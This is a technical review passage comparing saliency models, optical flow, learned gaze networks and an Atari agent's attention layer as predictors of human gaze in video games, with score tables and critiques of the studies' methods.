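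## How well the models predict gaze in driving and shooting games

Years before the Atari recordings, Robert Peters, Laurent Itti and others at the University of Southern California tracked people's eyes as they played console and PC games. They usually made their bottom-up map with the Itti-Koch model, adding flicker and motion channels. Peters and Itti (2006), in *A computational model of task-dependent influences on eye position*, tested this map on 216,000 frames from 24 five-minute sessions. The map had an NSS of 0.61, where 0 is chance. Combining it with a second map, learned from recorded gaze, raised the NSS to 2.42.

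### Learning where players look from the layout of the scene

Peters and Itti (2007), in *Beyond bottom-up*, based the learned map on the idea that scenes with similar layouts send the eye to similar places. Borji, Sihite and Itti, in *Computational Modeling of Top-down Visual Attention in Interactive Environments*, used the same method in 2011 and set out the steps:

1. Run the Itti-Koch filters on a frame to get 34 maps of brightness, colour and orientation.
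2. Average each map over the whole frame, over each quarter of it, and over each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. This gives 21 values per map and 714 in all, which together make a rough summary of the scene, called its gist.
3. Record where the player looked as a 20 by 15 grid, with a 1 in the cell the player looked at and 0 in the other 299.
4. Stack the summaries of all training frames as the rows of a matrix M and the gaze grids as the rows of a matrix N. Find the matrix W that brings MW closest to N.
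5. Multiply a new frame's summary by W to get its predicted gaze map.

This learned map predicted gaze about twice as well as the saliency map, and multiplying the two maps worked better than using either alone. On a racing track, the combined map shifted left as a left turn approached, as the players' eyes did.

If every frame had the same summary, this method would return the average gaze map, so it can beat the average only by using differences between scenes. Borji and colleagues compared the two on the older recordings, in which five people played Super Mario Kart, Pac-Man World, Mario Sunshine, Hulk and Wave Race. In every game but Wave Race, the average gaze map had a slightly higher NSS than the models that used the scene summary. Most of the learned map's lead over saliency therefore seems to have come from capturing where on the screen people usually look in these games.

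In *Applying computational tools to predict gaze direction in interactive visual environments*, Peters and Itti (2008) compared several bottom-up maps with the gaze of five players. Measures that picked out features unusual in the frame as a whole predicted gaze better than purely local ones, and measures sensitive to change did best. Sundstedt, Stavrakis and colleagues (2008) note in *A Psychophysical Study of Fixation Behavior in a Computer Game* that motion alone came first in this comparison, ahead of flicker and the full saliency map. The static channels seem to have diluted the motion signal, so a motion-only map is worth adding as a baseline for any game played in real time.

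The scores varied more from game to game than from player to player. Camera movement may explain some of this. In a first-person racing game, the image moves fastest near its edges and hardly at all around the point the car is heading for, which is where drivers mostly look. With a fixed camera, only the characters and objects move.

### Missile launches and explosions

Peters and Itti's *Congruence between model and human attention reveals unique signatures* tracked the prediction scores from moment to moment. Five people played the racing game Need for Speed: Underground and the flight-combat game Top Gun for a total of 4.7 hours, after practising each game until they met a set standard.

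Top Gun players spend most of their time looking for enemies on a radar screen and a direction finder near the bottom of the display. During this search, the Itti-Koch map had an NSS of about 0.3. After firing a missile, a player can only wait to see whether it hits, and the map's NSS rose to about 1.0. It peaked at about 1.75 when the missile destroyed its target, then fell almost to zero within 0.6 seconds as players went back to their instruments. The learned map's NSS instead fell below zero for several seconds while players watched the missile.

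*Integrating low-level and high-level visual influences on eye movement behavior* (Peters and Itti, 2007), a related conference abstract, describes players as task-driven during the search and "passively stimulus-driven" after firing. But NSS peaked within 50 milliseconds of the hit, too soon for an eye movement in response, and players were already watching the enemy plane, so the explosion can't have drawn their eyes to it. Players were looking there because of the task before the explosion made the place salient. A high NSS is therefore not evidence that saliency attracted the gaze.

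In the racing game, Peters and Itti analyzed 522 moments when a player began to recover from a crash. The learned map's score dropped, probably because players stopped watching the horizon and looked at the ground just ahead to get back on course. The saliency map's score didn't change. They suggest that something neither model captures was directing the players' eyes.

### GBVS against the average gaze map

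Borji and colleagues obtained the code for 14 bottom-up models from the models' developers and ran them on Top Gun and 3D Driving School, in which the player drives through a town and must obey traffic rules. GBVS had the highest NSS of the 14 in both games. The table also includes the earlier Itti-Koch scores, but these come from different sets of frames.

| Study | Game | Map | NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
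| Peters and Itti | 24 console sessions | Itti-Koch with flicker and motion | 0.61 |
| Peters and Itti | Top Gun, away from missile launches | Itti-Koch with flicker and motion | about 0.3 |
| Borji and colleagues | 3D Driving School | GBVS | 1.01 |
| Borji and colleagues | 3D Driving School | Average gaze of other players | 2.03 |
| Borji and colleagues | Top Gun | GBVS | 0.99 |
| Borji and colleagues | Top Gun | Average gaze of other players | 2.3 |

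In both games, GBVS, the best bottom-up model, predicted gaze less well than a Gaussian fixed at the centre of the screen, and the Gaussian did less well than the average gaze map. GBVS's NSS was at most half that of the average gaze map. Borji and colleagues show the Gaussian's results only in a chart.

For their own recordings, Borji and colleagues had ten licensed drivers use a steering wheel and pedals to play three driving games for five minutes each, after five minutes of practice. They count about 1.5 million "fixations", but these are eye-tracker samples, exactly eight per frame, because the tracker took 240 samples a second and the game ran at 30 frames a second. The recordings contain only 10,518 saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Any significance test that treats the samples as independent will greatly overstate the evidence.

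They added the older recordings to these, for a total of 11 games. The Itti-Koch map scored above chance, but in every game it was the worst of the predictors they compared. In the driving games, the positions of the wheel, pedals and other controls predicted gaze better than the average gaze map did. These settings contain no information about the picture except what the player's actions reveal. Labels people assigned to each frame, such as "left turn" or "red light", also predicted gaze better than the average map.

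In Top Gun, the best predictor was a regression that took the saliency map as its summary of the scene and learned which maps went with which gaze positions. The pattern of saliency evidently indicated what was happening in the game, even though players often didn't look at its peaks. A saliency map can therefore help a learned model predict gaze even when people don't look at salient things.

### Predicting the next object

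A person driving or cooking needs particular objects in a particular order, which a summary of the whole scene doesn't represent. In *An Object-Based Bayesian Framework for Top-Down Visual Attention* (2012), Borji, Sihite and Itti built a model that predicts which object a player will look at next and then converts that object into a place on the screen. They tested it on Hot Dog Bush, a game in which the player serves customers food and drinks at a hot-dog stand.

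People tagged the objects in the recorded frames, using 15 kinds of object. Saccades don't always land exactly on an object, so the program assigned each landing point to several objects, with a probability that fell off with distance. It then learned two things from the training players: which object tends to follow which, and how the presence of each object affects where people look. With Y_t for the object the player looked at last and F_j for whether object j is now on the screen, the prediction is

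P(Y_(t+1)) ∝ P(Y_(t+1) | Y_t) · Π_j P(Y_(t+1) | F_j)

For instance, if players who have just looked at a bun usually look at a sausage next, the first factor raises the sausage's probability. If they do this only when a cooked sausage is ready, the second factor lowers that probability until one is. Another learned table, P(X | Y), gives the probability of each of the 300 screen cells for each object. This suits a game whose objects stay in the same places, but it would work less well for cars, which can appear almost anywhere on a road.

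Borji and colleagues scored the models by a version of NSS designed to limit the advantage of the average gaze map. They calculated NSS ten times, each time leaving out more of the saccades that landed where players usually look, and averaged the results. The object-based model did better than the Gaussian, the average gaze map and the regression from scene summaries. They show the size of the gain mostly in charts, and the only score they give in the text is 1.5, for a variant with a hidden "brain state" that influences the choice of object.

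A Gaussian centred on the mouse pointer also did well, though not as well as the object-based model, so some of the accuracy came from players looking where they are about to click. Replacing the human tags with an automatic object detector lowered the accuracy, but the model still outperformed the others.

The test included only five players and 1,569 saccades. For 3D Driving School and Top Gun, the 2012 paper reports results for its scene-summary classifiers instead of the object-based model. In all three games, almost all of the 14 bottom-up models scored below both the Gaussian and the average gaze map, and some were no better than chance. The journal version, *What/Where to Look Next* (Borji, Sihite and Itti, 2014), covers the same three types of game and again compares the approach with 14 bottom-up models.

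### How the task directs gaze

Sundstedt and colleagues designed a maze game in which a saliency map could not distinguish the correct path from the dead ends, because both had the same kind of grey texture. Players steered a red ball through the maze from a fixed overhead view. Forty people took part, ten in each of four conditions: playing, playing with five more red balls placed where they could not interfere, playing with those extra balls and sound effects, and watching, without instructions, a recording of someone else's game.

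In all four conditions, most fixations fell on the correct path and the tops of the walls beside it. The extra balls had no measurable effect, even though they were red in a grey scene. People who only watched distributed their gaze much as players did, which Sundstedt and colleagues take to mean that viewers adopt the task even without being given one. With ten people per condition, the study could have missed a modest difference between watching and playing. The preference for the correct path is stronger evidence that the task guides gaze, because neither contrast nor a general habit of looking at the middle would explain it.

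Commercial-style 3D games have richer scenes, in which task and contrast are harder to separate. Bernhard, Stavrakis and Wimmer (2010), in *An empirical pipeline to derive gaze prediction heuristics for 3D action games*, addressed this by recording which objects people looked at in a first-person shooter. They related gaze to properties such as the object's category and the player's current task, and used the results to predict gaze in new scenes. Players looked at doors and columns as they found their way around, but never at the ceiling lights, which a saliency map marked as highly salient. The predictions matched gaze best when players were attending to a task in the game.

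Studies of everyday activities suggest why. Itti and Borji describe an experiment by Ballard and colleagues (1995) in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks. They looked at a block in the pattern, then at a matching block in the supply, then back at the pattern to check the position, and finally at the place where the block had to go. Each fixation provided information for the next step. Before the ball arrives, cricket batsmen look at the spot where they expect it to bounce, which may have no contrast at all at that moment. Drivers who took the same road three times looked more and more consistently near the left of the horizon.

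Bernhard and colleagues cite Rothkopf and colleagues (2007) as showing that, in virtual environments too, most of the things people look at during a task are relevant to it. Steering and pedal positions indicate which step of the task the driver has reached, so these findings explain why they predicted gaze so well in the driving games.

### What remains after allowing for position

Defenders of bottom-up models reply that the models still score above chance. Peters and Itti conclude from their comparison that simple algorithms can account for "a significant portion" of gaze in games. Itti and Borji add that the main character in a scene may also be the most conspicuous thing in it. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that colour helps to predict gaze in commercial games because designers give important objects salient colours. Itti and Borji also argue that many comparisons are unfair because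 the model lacks people's knowledge of what they are looking for.

All of this is reasonable, but centre bias alone could produce an above-chance score. A short calculation shows how much of the score it could explain. Let z_B be the saliency map and z_A the average gaze map, both in standard deviations from their means, and let ρ be the correlation between them across the pixels. Then

z_B = ρ z_A + e

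where e is the part of the saliency map that is uncorrelated with the average gaze map. Taking the values at the places where players looked gives

NSS_B = ρ · NSS_A + e_gaze

The last term, e_gaze, is what the saliency map adds. For GBVS in 3D Driving School, 1.01 = 2.03ρ + e_gaze, assuming that ρ is about the same in every frame. GBVS therefore adds 0.40 if ρ is 0.3 and nothing if ρ is 0.5. In Top Gun, it adds nothing if ρ is 0.43. Borji and colleagues don't report these correlations, but values this high are plausible, given how strongly GBVS favours the centre in photographs. The same formula works for a centred Gaussian. If the Gaussian's NSS in 3D Driving School were 1.5, GBVS would add nothing to it once their correlation reached 0.67.

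This calculation doesn't separate habit from the demands of the task. Borji and colleagues point out that designers often put the main character or the road in the middle of the screen, so players may have to look there.

The best evidence that saliency adds something to the learned map comes from *Beyond bottom-up*, where multiplying the two maps improved on the learned map alone. The learned map already reflects where players usually look, so the saliency map may have contributed information about the particular frame. However, multiplying two maps also sharpens their shared peaks, which can raise NSS by itself. A simple control would be to multiply the learned map by the saliency map of a different frame from the same game. Only the improvement over that product would be due to what was on the screen at the time.

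Peters and Itti provide a second piece of evidence from trying to detect missile launches in the recordings. Eye position alone gave an AUC of 0.77, the match between gaze and the saliency and learned maps gave 0.84, and the two maps without gaze data gave 0.59. For destroyed targets, the figures were 0.81, 0.89 and 0.69. The match between gaze and image therefore contains information that eye position alone does not, but these figures don't separate the saliency map's contribution from the learned map's.

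## How well the Itti-Koch model predicts gaze in Atari games

In the driving and shooting games, the Itti-Koch map predicted gaze poorly but better than chance. Averaged over 20 Atari games, it predicted gaze no better than a map of random numbers. A network trained on recordings of gaze in these Atari games predicts new gaze very accurately, which shows that the gaze is far from random.

### The recordings

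All the figures come from one research group, based mainly at the University of Texas at Austin. *Learning Attention Model from Human for Visuomotor Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) scored the Itti-Koch map on eight games. *AGIL*, a longer study from the same year, covers the same games and describes 1,335 minutes of play by three amateurs, with an average gaze-tracking error of 0.44 degrees.

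The two papers give identical AUC and KL scores for every game, yet according to the first, the data came from a single player, so it is unclear how many people's play the scores reflect. In *AGIL*, the test set for each game has only about as many frames as one trial, so a score may reflect just 15 minutes of one person's play.

*Atari-HEAD* is a much larger dataset, for which Zhang and colleagues recorded 117 hours of play (7.9 million frames) in 20 games, including the original eight. The average eye-tracking error was 0.40 degrees, or about 1.5 pixels horizontally and 3 pixels vertically in a raw Atari frame, which is small enough to tell most game objects apart.

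### Whether the pause makes gaze more deliberate

In *Atari-HEAD*, players could pause the game at every frame. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), which uses the same recordings, points out that this lets players look at every critical place before they act. If they often do so, the recordings would contain more deliberate gaze than ordinary play, and the Itti-Koch model would seem to predict gaze less well than it does in ordinary play.

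Laboratory experiments give reason for this worry. *On the Importance of Relative Salience* describes a 2008 study by Donk and van Zoest, who asked people to look as fast as they could at the more conspicuous of two tilted lines. People who moved their eyes within about 250 milliseconds of the lines appearing usually chose correctly, but slower eye movements were no better than chance. In *Oculomotor Evidence for Top-Down Control following the Initial Saccade*, people had to find a line with a particular tilt, and the longer they took to respond, the more likely their first eye movement was to go to it. Conspicuousness thus seems to guide eye movements briefly, before the person's goal begins to guide them. A player who studies a frozen frame for a second is looking for much longer than this early period.

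But players seldom paused. *CR-Eyes* reports that in Asterix, Seaquest and H.E.R.O., most frames stayed on the screen for 50 milliseconds, the minimum at the game's top speed of 20 frames a second, and that players paused mainly in complex situations. Across all 20 games, 117 hours of play and 7.9 million frames give an average of 53 milliseconds per frame. If no frame lasted less than 50 milliseconds, pauses took up about 6 per cent of the playing time. The tracker took 1,000 samples a second, and the dataset has about 41 usable samples per frame, which also leaves little room for long pauses.

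The slow speed, 20 frames a second instead of the emulator's usual 60, may matter more because it affects nearly every frame. But the laboratory result applies to when a new display first appears, and in a game most of the picture has usually been there for some time, whether or not the player can pause. The pause therefore probably explains little of the Itti-Koch model's failure.

The published scores for the Itti-Koch map average over frames that lasted 50 milliseconds and frames that lasted more than 250. Zhang and colleagues released files that record how long the player spent on each frame, so a researcher could score the two groups separately.

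### Scores in 20 games

Zhang and colleagues compare three maps with gaze. The first is an Itti-Koch map. The second is optical flow, computed by Gunnar Farnebäck's method from each frame and the one before it. The method fits a quadratic surface, xᵀAx + bᵀx + c, to the brightness around each pixel. If that piece of the picture moves by d, A stays the same and b changes to

b′ = b − 2Ad

so the program can solve for the movement:

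d = ½ A⁻¹(b − b′)

The map shows the length of d at each pixel and ignores its direction. Guo and colleagues' published settings for the same method include three image scales, each half the size of the last, and averaging over a 15-pixel window. A flat black area has no brightness pattern to follow, so its flow is close to zero.

The third map comes from a gaze network. It passes four consecutive greyscale frames through three convolutional layers, then expands the result into a gaze map through three more layers. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each game on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest.

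The table lists the games by the Itti-Koch map's AUC. The last row is the average over games.

| Game | Itti-Koch AUC | Itti-Koch NSS | Itti-Koch KL | Flow AUC | Flow KL | Gaze network AUC | Gaze network KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 0.673 | 0.56 | 3.89 | 0.717 | 11.30 | 0.956 | 1.75 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.654 | 0.31 | 3.82 | 0.684 | 12.02 | 0.984 | 0.94 |
| Berzerk | 0.630 | 0.83 | 3.90 | 0.646 | 12.96 | 0.966 | 1.53 |
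| Venture | 0.608 | 0.45 | 3.85 | 0.659 | 12.34 | 0.960 | 1.61 |
| Demon Attack | 0.576 | −0.25 | 4.84 | 0.764 | 9.67 | 0.980 | 1.08 |
| Freeway | 0.562 | −0.16 | 4.29 | 0.700 | 10.86 | 0.976 | 1.13 |
| H.E.R.O. | 0.554 | 0.15 | 3.96 | 0.707 | 11.24 | 0.979 | 1.06 |
| Phoenix | 0.549 | −0.26 | 4.92 | 0.742 | 10.42 | 0.980 | 1.15 |
| Asterix | 0.526 | 0.10 | 4.17 | 0.711 | 9.96 | 0.966 | 1.56 |
| Breakout | 0.499 | −0.05 | 4.38 | 0.665 | 13.11 | 0.972 | 1.27 |
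| River Raid | 0.482 | 0.06 | 4.25 | 0.727 | 9.51 | 0.966 | 1.50 |
| Space Invaders | 0.468 | −0.28 | 4.76 | 0.613 | 14.35 | 0.982 | 1.15 |
| Enduro | 0.465 | −0.25 | 4.45 | 0.728 | 8.67 | 0.988 | 0.83 |
| Frostbite | 0.464 | −0.09 | 4.35 | 0.620 | 12.77 | 0.961 | 1.53 |
| Road Runner | 0.421 | −0.23 | 4.23 | 0.770 | 8.05 | 0.973 | 1.31 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.416 | −0.38 | 4.69 | 0.668 | 12.15 | 0.945 | 1.86 |
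| Alien | 0.396 | −0.44 | 4.71 | 0.730 | 8.07 | 0.973 | 1.31 |
| Name This Game | 0.367 | −0.56 | 4.86 | 0.609 | 14.04 | 0.977 | 1.11 |
| Seaquest | 0.345 | −0.26 | 4.80 | 0.742 | 10.15 | 0.964 | 1.47 |
| Bank Heist | 0.302 | −0.64 | 4.51 | 0.687 | 11.09 | 0.974 | 1.29 |
| Average | 0.498 | −0.07 | 4.38 | 0.694 | 11.14 | 0.971 | 1.32 |

The Itti-Koch map's average AUC across the 20 games is 0.498, which is close to chance. Treating the games as a sample of Atari games gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.55. The average KL of 4.38 is also about what a blank map would score. The map's AUC is above chance in nine games and below it in eleven, although Breakout's 0.499 is effectively chance.

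Three of the nine successes are doubtful, because in Demon Attack, Freeway and Phoenix the AUC is above 0.5 but the NSS is negative. This can happen when players look at places that are more salient than most of the screen but less salient than the map's average, because a few strong peaks elsewhere raise the average. Much of an Atari screen is often empty, so a place can fairly easily be more salient than most of it.

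In the other six games, the map is above chance on AUC, NSS and CC, though only barely in Asterix. Those six also have the lowest KL scores, all below the roughly 4.3 expected of a blank map. In Berzerk, Venture and Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves a small figure through rooms with few other objects, so the things worth watching may also be the ones that stand out. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't fit Centipede, whose screen is full of mushrooms.

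### Why some games fall below chance

An AUC well below 0.5 means that the map contains information about gaze but ranks places in the wrong order. In Bank Heist, where the map's AUC is 0.302, players consistently look at places the model ranks low. Reversing that map, so that the least salient places got the highest values, would raise its AUC to 0.698, slightly above optical flow's 0.687.

This is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling. *AGIL* reports Itti-Koch AUCs for eight of the same games, and they differ from those in the table by at most 0.018. But the two datasets may share some recordings, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent replication. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the low scores, and the explanations below are guesses.

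Fixed parts of the display may be responsible. Seaquest shows a score at the top and an oxygen gauge at the bottom. A contrast model is likely to mark both as salient, but *CR-Eyes* found that players mostly looked near the centre. Rescoring the map with both covered, or with shuffled AUC, would test this explanation.

Maze walls may also help explain the model's below-chance scores. In Alien, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, which Zhang and colleagues describe as path-planning games, the player steers along plain corridors between brightly coloured walls. The model would tend to mark the walls, while the player looks along the corridors. It scores well below chance on all three games. But Zhang and colleagues also describe H.E.R.O. and Montezuma's Revenge as maze games, and the model scores above chance on both, so walls can't be the whole explanation.

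Players also have to choose between objects that look the same. *AGIL* includes two Seaquest frames in which the player's gaze shows which of two identical enemies the submarine is about to attack. A model based on contrast cannot distinguish the target from the other enemy. This alone would move the score towards chance, not below it, but the model may also mark several other enemies while the player watches one.

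The action predictions in *Atari-HEAD* give this idea some support. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict the player's next action, with and without a predicted gaze map. The gaze map helped most in Name This Game, Alien, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Frostbite, where many relevant objects are on the screen at once. The Itti-Koch map's AUC averages 0.42 in those six games and 0.53 in the other fourteen. Across all 20 games, the benefit from gaze correlates only loosely with the Itti-Koch AUC (about −0.45). Bank Heist is a clear exception, with the lowest AUC but hardly any improvement in action predictions from gaze.

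Knowledge of the game may also lead players to look away from conspicuous things. *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search* reports that people searching virtual farm scenes looked at less salient regions as the scenes became more complex. The paper's explanation is that people relied on what they had learned about where things would be. Atari players also learn where things will be, and may look at an empty place where they expect an enemy to appear.

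Players may not need to look directly at a conspicuous object, because they can follow it with their peripheral vision. In *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, Krauss and Yairi (2026) tested how much the area away from the gaze matters in all 20 games. They trained networks to predict players' actions from either the whole frame or only the part within about 6 degrees of the gaze. Removing the rest of the frame reduced the networks' accuracy advantage over always guessing the most common action by a median of 35 to 44 per cent, depending on what other information they had. Removing the gaze map reduced it by only 2 to 3 per cent.

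These figures suggest that players use a good deal of what they don't look at. Gaze still matters, because a circle with a radius of 6 degrees covers only about 9 per cent of the screen but preserved more than half of the networks' advantage. Krauss and Yairi also warn that the outer part of a frame can reveal things the player had noticed earlier, which would make that part seem more important than it is. An Itti-Koch map that predicts gaze badly may still mark objects that affect the player's decisions.

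### Why AUC and KL disagree about optical flow

Optical flow scores better than the Itti-Koch map on AUC, NSS and CC in all 20 games, but worse on KL in all 20. Which baseline looks better therefore depends on the metric reported.

Breakout shows how this happens. Little moves except the ball and the paddle, so the flow map is nearly zero over most of the screen. Suppose the map has one uniform value over 2 per cent of the screen and zero elsewhere, and 35 per cent of the player's gaze falls within that 2 per cent. The map would have an AUC of 0.665, an NSS of about 2.4 and a KL of about 12. The real scores are 0.665, 2.24 and 13.1, so this simplified description is close to the truth.

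The flow map's KL is high because some gaze falls where the map is zero. The Itti-Koch map peaks in the wrong places, but it avoids most of this penalty because it spreads some saliency widely.

Spreading half of the flow map's total evenly over the screen would cut its KL in this example to about 3.6, below the Itti-Koch map's. Motion therefore predicts gaze better than static contrast in these games, even though its KL score is worse. Motion alone also did better than the full saliency map in the console games that players controlled in real time.

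Flow also predicts gaze poorly in some games. Its lowest NSS, 0.61, is in the racing game Enduro, perhaps because, as in other racing games, the picture moves least where the driver looks. In Space Invaders, where a whole block of enemies moves together, its AUC is only 0.613.

### Adding the Itti-Koch map to a gaze network

A map that predicts gaze badly might still help a network that combines it with other information. The full gaze network in *AGIL* has three channels, which take the frames, the optical flow and the Itti-Koch map. Each channel produces its own output, and the network averages them. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with different channels to see what each one added. Zhang and colleagues also give AUC and KL for a network that received only the flow. The averages over the eight games are:

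| Map or network | AUC | NSS | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itti-Koch map, no training | 0.509 | 0.01 | 4.31 |
| Flow map, no training | 0.707 | 1.28 | 10.77 |
| Network with flow only | 0.959 | – | 1.55 |
| Network with frames only | 0.963 | 6.11 | 1.49 |
| Network with frames and Itti-Koch | 0.963 | 6.11 | 1.49 |
| Network with frames and flow | 0.965 | 6.30 | 1.44 |
| Network with all three | 0.965 | 6.27 | 1.44 |

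Adding the Itti-Koch map to the frames barely improved gaze prediction. NSS rose in four games and fell in four, but the changes were so small that retraining the same network might produce them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention in these tasks differs from bottom-up saliency and is hard to infer from it.

The experiment can't show that contrast is irrelevant to gaze, because the network could already see the contrast. An Itti-Koch map S is computed from the frame I by a fixed formula. Once the network has I, knowing S as well can't change the best possible prediction of the gaze G:

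P(G | I, S) = P(G | I)

Even if players looked only at the most salient place in every frame, a network with enough training could learn to find that place from the pixels, so adding the Itti-Koch map would not improve its predictions. Its first layers can learn edge and brightness filters much like those in the Itti-Koch model. The map could add information if Zhang and colleagues computed it from colour frames, since the network received only grey ones, but they don't say which they used.

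A redundant input can still make learning easier. Optical flow is also largely computable from the four frames the network receives, yet adding it raised the average NSS by 0.19. About half of that gain came from Venture, where NSS rose from 5.43 to 6.22. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the importance of the monsters' speed in that game. The ablation therefore shows that the Itti-Koch map did not make learning easier for this network with this much training data. It might help a network trained on only a few minutes of gaze data.

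The flow-only network's result weakens the claim that gaze is hard to infer from saliency. The raw flow map has an AUC of 0.71, but a network trained on flow alone reaches 0.96 by learning how gaze relates to flow. Neither paper trains a network on the Itti-Koch map alone, which would be the corresponding test for saliency. Such a network might do well, because the map shows the layout of objects even when its peaks are in the wrong places. Similarly, in Top Gun, a regression based on the pattern of saliency predicted gaze much better than saliency itself did.

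Schütt and colleagues note that a face or an object can attract attention bottom-up, just as a patch of contrast can. Low scores for the Itti-Koch map are therefore evidence only against simple contrast as a predictor. They do not show whether an enemy attracts the eye because it looks like a character or because the player has a reason to watch it.

### The versions that have no score

Zhang and colleagues note that they compared the gaze network only with basic versions of the saliency and flow models. They don't name their Itti-Koch software. One of them also worked on Guo and colleagues' study, so they may have run pySaliencyMap on grey frames. That would explain why their saliency tool lacks colour, but this is a guess.

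The Atari average of 0.498 comes from one unnamed implementation with unknown settings, and different software could change the result considerably, as it does on photographs. A better implementation might score above chance, but it would need a much higher score to approach the gaze network's 0.971.

The studies also don't test each game's average gaze map as a baseline, though it was the hardest simple baseline to beat in the driving and shooting games. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the gaze network's success comes from learning where people usually look. Enduro, where the network does best, is a driving game in which an average map might do well too.

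Zhang and colleagues did not score GBVS. Mousavi and colleagues ran it on Atari frames but compared its output with mouse clicks, not recorded gaze. The closest evidence from eye tracking is in *Digging Deeper into Egocentric Gaze Prediction* (2019), which tested Itti-Koch, GBVS and optical flow on first-person video of people doing everyday tasks. All three predicted gaze only weakly, and combining them helped somewhat.

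GBVS is biased towards the centre of the image, so it would probably score higher than Itti-Koch in Atari games such as Seaquest, where players look mostly near the centre. A higher score there would mean little unless GBVS also beat a centred Gaussian and the average gaze map.

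## Testing an agent's built-in attention against both models

The gaze networks that easily outperformed the Itti-Koch map were trained on recorded gaze. An agent trained only on the game's score is a fairer comparison for Itti-Koch and GBVS. Mousavi and colleagues compared the map from an agent's built-in attention layer with both models in five Atari games, and theirs still seems to be the only study to do so.

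### How the attention layer weighs the frame

The attention layer in Mousavi and colleagues' agent uses the 64 numbers C_i to give each cell i of its 7 by 7 grid a score,

f_i = tanh(w_h · h + w_c · C_i)

where h is the network's memory from the previous step, w_h and w_c are learned weights, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

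α_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The weighted sum Σ α_i C_i goes into two layers of 64 memory units, which feed the outputs for the actions.

These formulas limit how sharply the attention map can focus on one cell. Since every score lies between −1 and 1, the largest possible weight is e², or about 7.4, times the smallest. One cell can therefore supply at most about 13 per cent of what reaches the rest of the network, compared with 2 per cent if all 49 cells share equally. AUC and NSS don't reflect this limit, because both ignore the overall scale of a map.

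The memory term w_h · h is the same for every cell in a frame, and tanh preserves the order of its inputs. The agent's memory can therefore make the map sharper or flatter, but it can't change which cell ranks highest. That depends only on the contents of each cell's 36-pixel patch. Two identical enemies in identical surroundings get the same weight, just as they do from Itti-Koch. If the code follows the printed formulas, the agent's advantage over a contrast model is that it has learned from the game's score which patterns to weight heavily.

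The layer also receives no coordinates, so it can't learn to favour the middle of the screen regardless of what appears there. It can still produce nearly the same map on every frame if the same things, like the road in Enduro, always appear in the same places.

### Training and the click test

Mousavi and colleagues trained the attention layer together with the rest of the network, using the ordinary Q-learning error and no human data. Each agent trained for 2 million steps with a discount factor of 0.99. The share of random moves fell from 100 to 10 per cent over the first million steps. They report no game scores, so readers can't tell how well the agents played. They seem to have used one agent per game.

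Three people who were not expert players supplied the human data. They first played the five games to get used to them, then watched a recording of the agent playing one episode of each game and clicked where they thought a player should look. The recordings ran at five frames a second because the viewers found it hard to concentrate at higher speeds.

Even at that speed, the clicking must have been demanding. The Pong episode has 13,846 frames, each shown for a fifth of a second, so it takes 46 minutes to watch. A viewer who took a quarter of a second to react would have clicked on a later frame than the one that prompted the click. Mousavi and colleagues don't say how many frames received clicks or how they combined the three viewers' clicks.

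### Scores in the five games

| Game | Frames | Attention NSS | Itti-Koch NSS | GBVS NSS | Attention AUC | Itti-Koch AUC | GBVS AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 724 | 1.326 | −0.112 | −0.074 | 0.787 | 0.453 | 0.489 |
| Enduro | 2,914 | 0.699 | −0.048 | −0.083 | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.578 |
| Phoenix | 575 | 0.187 | 0.267 | −0.143 | 0.529 | 0.599 | 0.485 |
| Pong | 13,846 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.179 | 0.760 | 0.472 | 0.478 |
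| Seaquest | 577 | 0.571 | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.694 | 0.540 | 0.564 |
| Average of games | | 0.726 | 0.052 | −0.013 | 0.692 | 0.531 | 0.519 |

Mousavi and colleagues write that attention did significantly better than both models on both metrics in all five games. Their own table contradicts this for Phoenix, where Itti-Koch leads on both NSS and AUC and the attention map is barely above chance. They do acknowledge weaker results in Phoenix and Seaquest, which they attribute to fast-moving enemies and too little training.

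They report no significance test either. A paired t-test on the five games gives p-values of about 0.05 for attention's lead over Itti-Koch on NSS and 0.09 on AUC. The p-values for its lead over GBVS are about 0.02 and 0.03, respectively. Five games are very few for such a test, but the lead over GBVS looks reasonably secure and the lead over Itti-Koch less so.

GBVS beats Itti-Koch on photographs but has no advantage here. Each model scores higher in some games, and without Phoenix their average NSS is nearly equal, at 0.02 for GBVS and zero for Itti-Koch. This may be because most of GBVS's lead on photographs comes from its bias towards the centre, which helps only if people click near the middle of the screen.

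In Pong, both classical maps score above chance on NSS but below chance on AUC. This can happen if a few clicks land on strong peaks, which raise the average NSS, while most land in low-ranked areas of the map.

### How far clicks can stand in for gaze

Watching instead of playing may not matter much, since people who watched the maze game looked at much the same places as people who played it. Clicking is a bigger concern because a click records a deliberate judgement about what matters, whereas much of a player's looking is quick and habitual.

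Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, recorded the eye movements of two monkeys that had learned to play a version of Pac-Man. They then showed ten people 100 game situations each and asked them to mark the tiles most relevant to the monkey's next turn. The people largely agreed with one another, but their marks predicted the monkeys' gaze less well than the attention of a neural network trained to copy the monkeys' moves did. People may be better at judging where other people look than where monkeys look. Still, Mousavi and colleagues did not report whether their clickers agreed, and agreement would not have shown that the clicks matched gaze.

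The Itti-Koch scores also depend on whether the map is compared with gaze or clicks. Four of the five games are in *Atari-HEAD*, where the Itti-Koch map of Zhang and colleagues averages an AUC of 0.46 against recorded gaze. The average for the same four games is 0.55 against the clicks. Different software could explain the gap, or people may click on conspicuous things more readily than they look at them.

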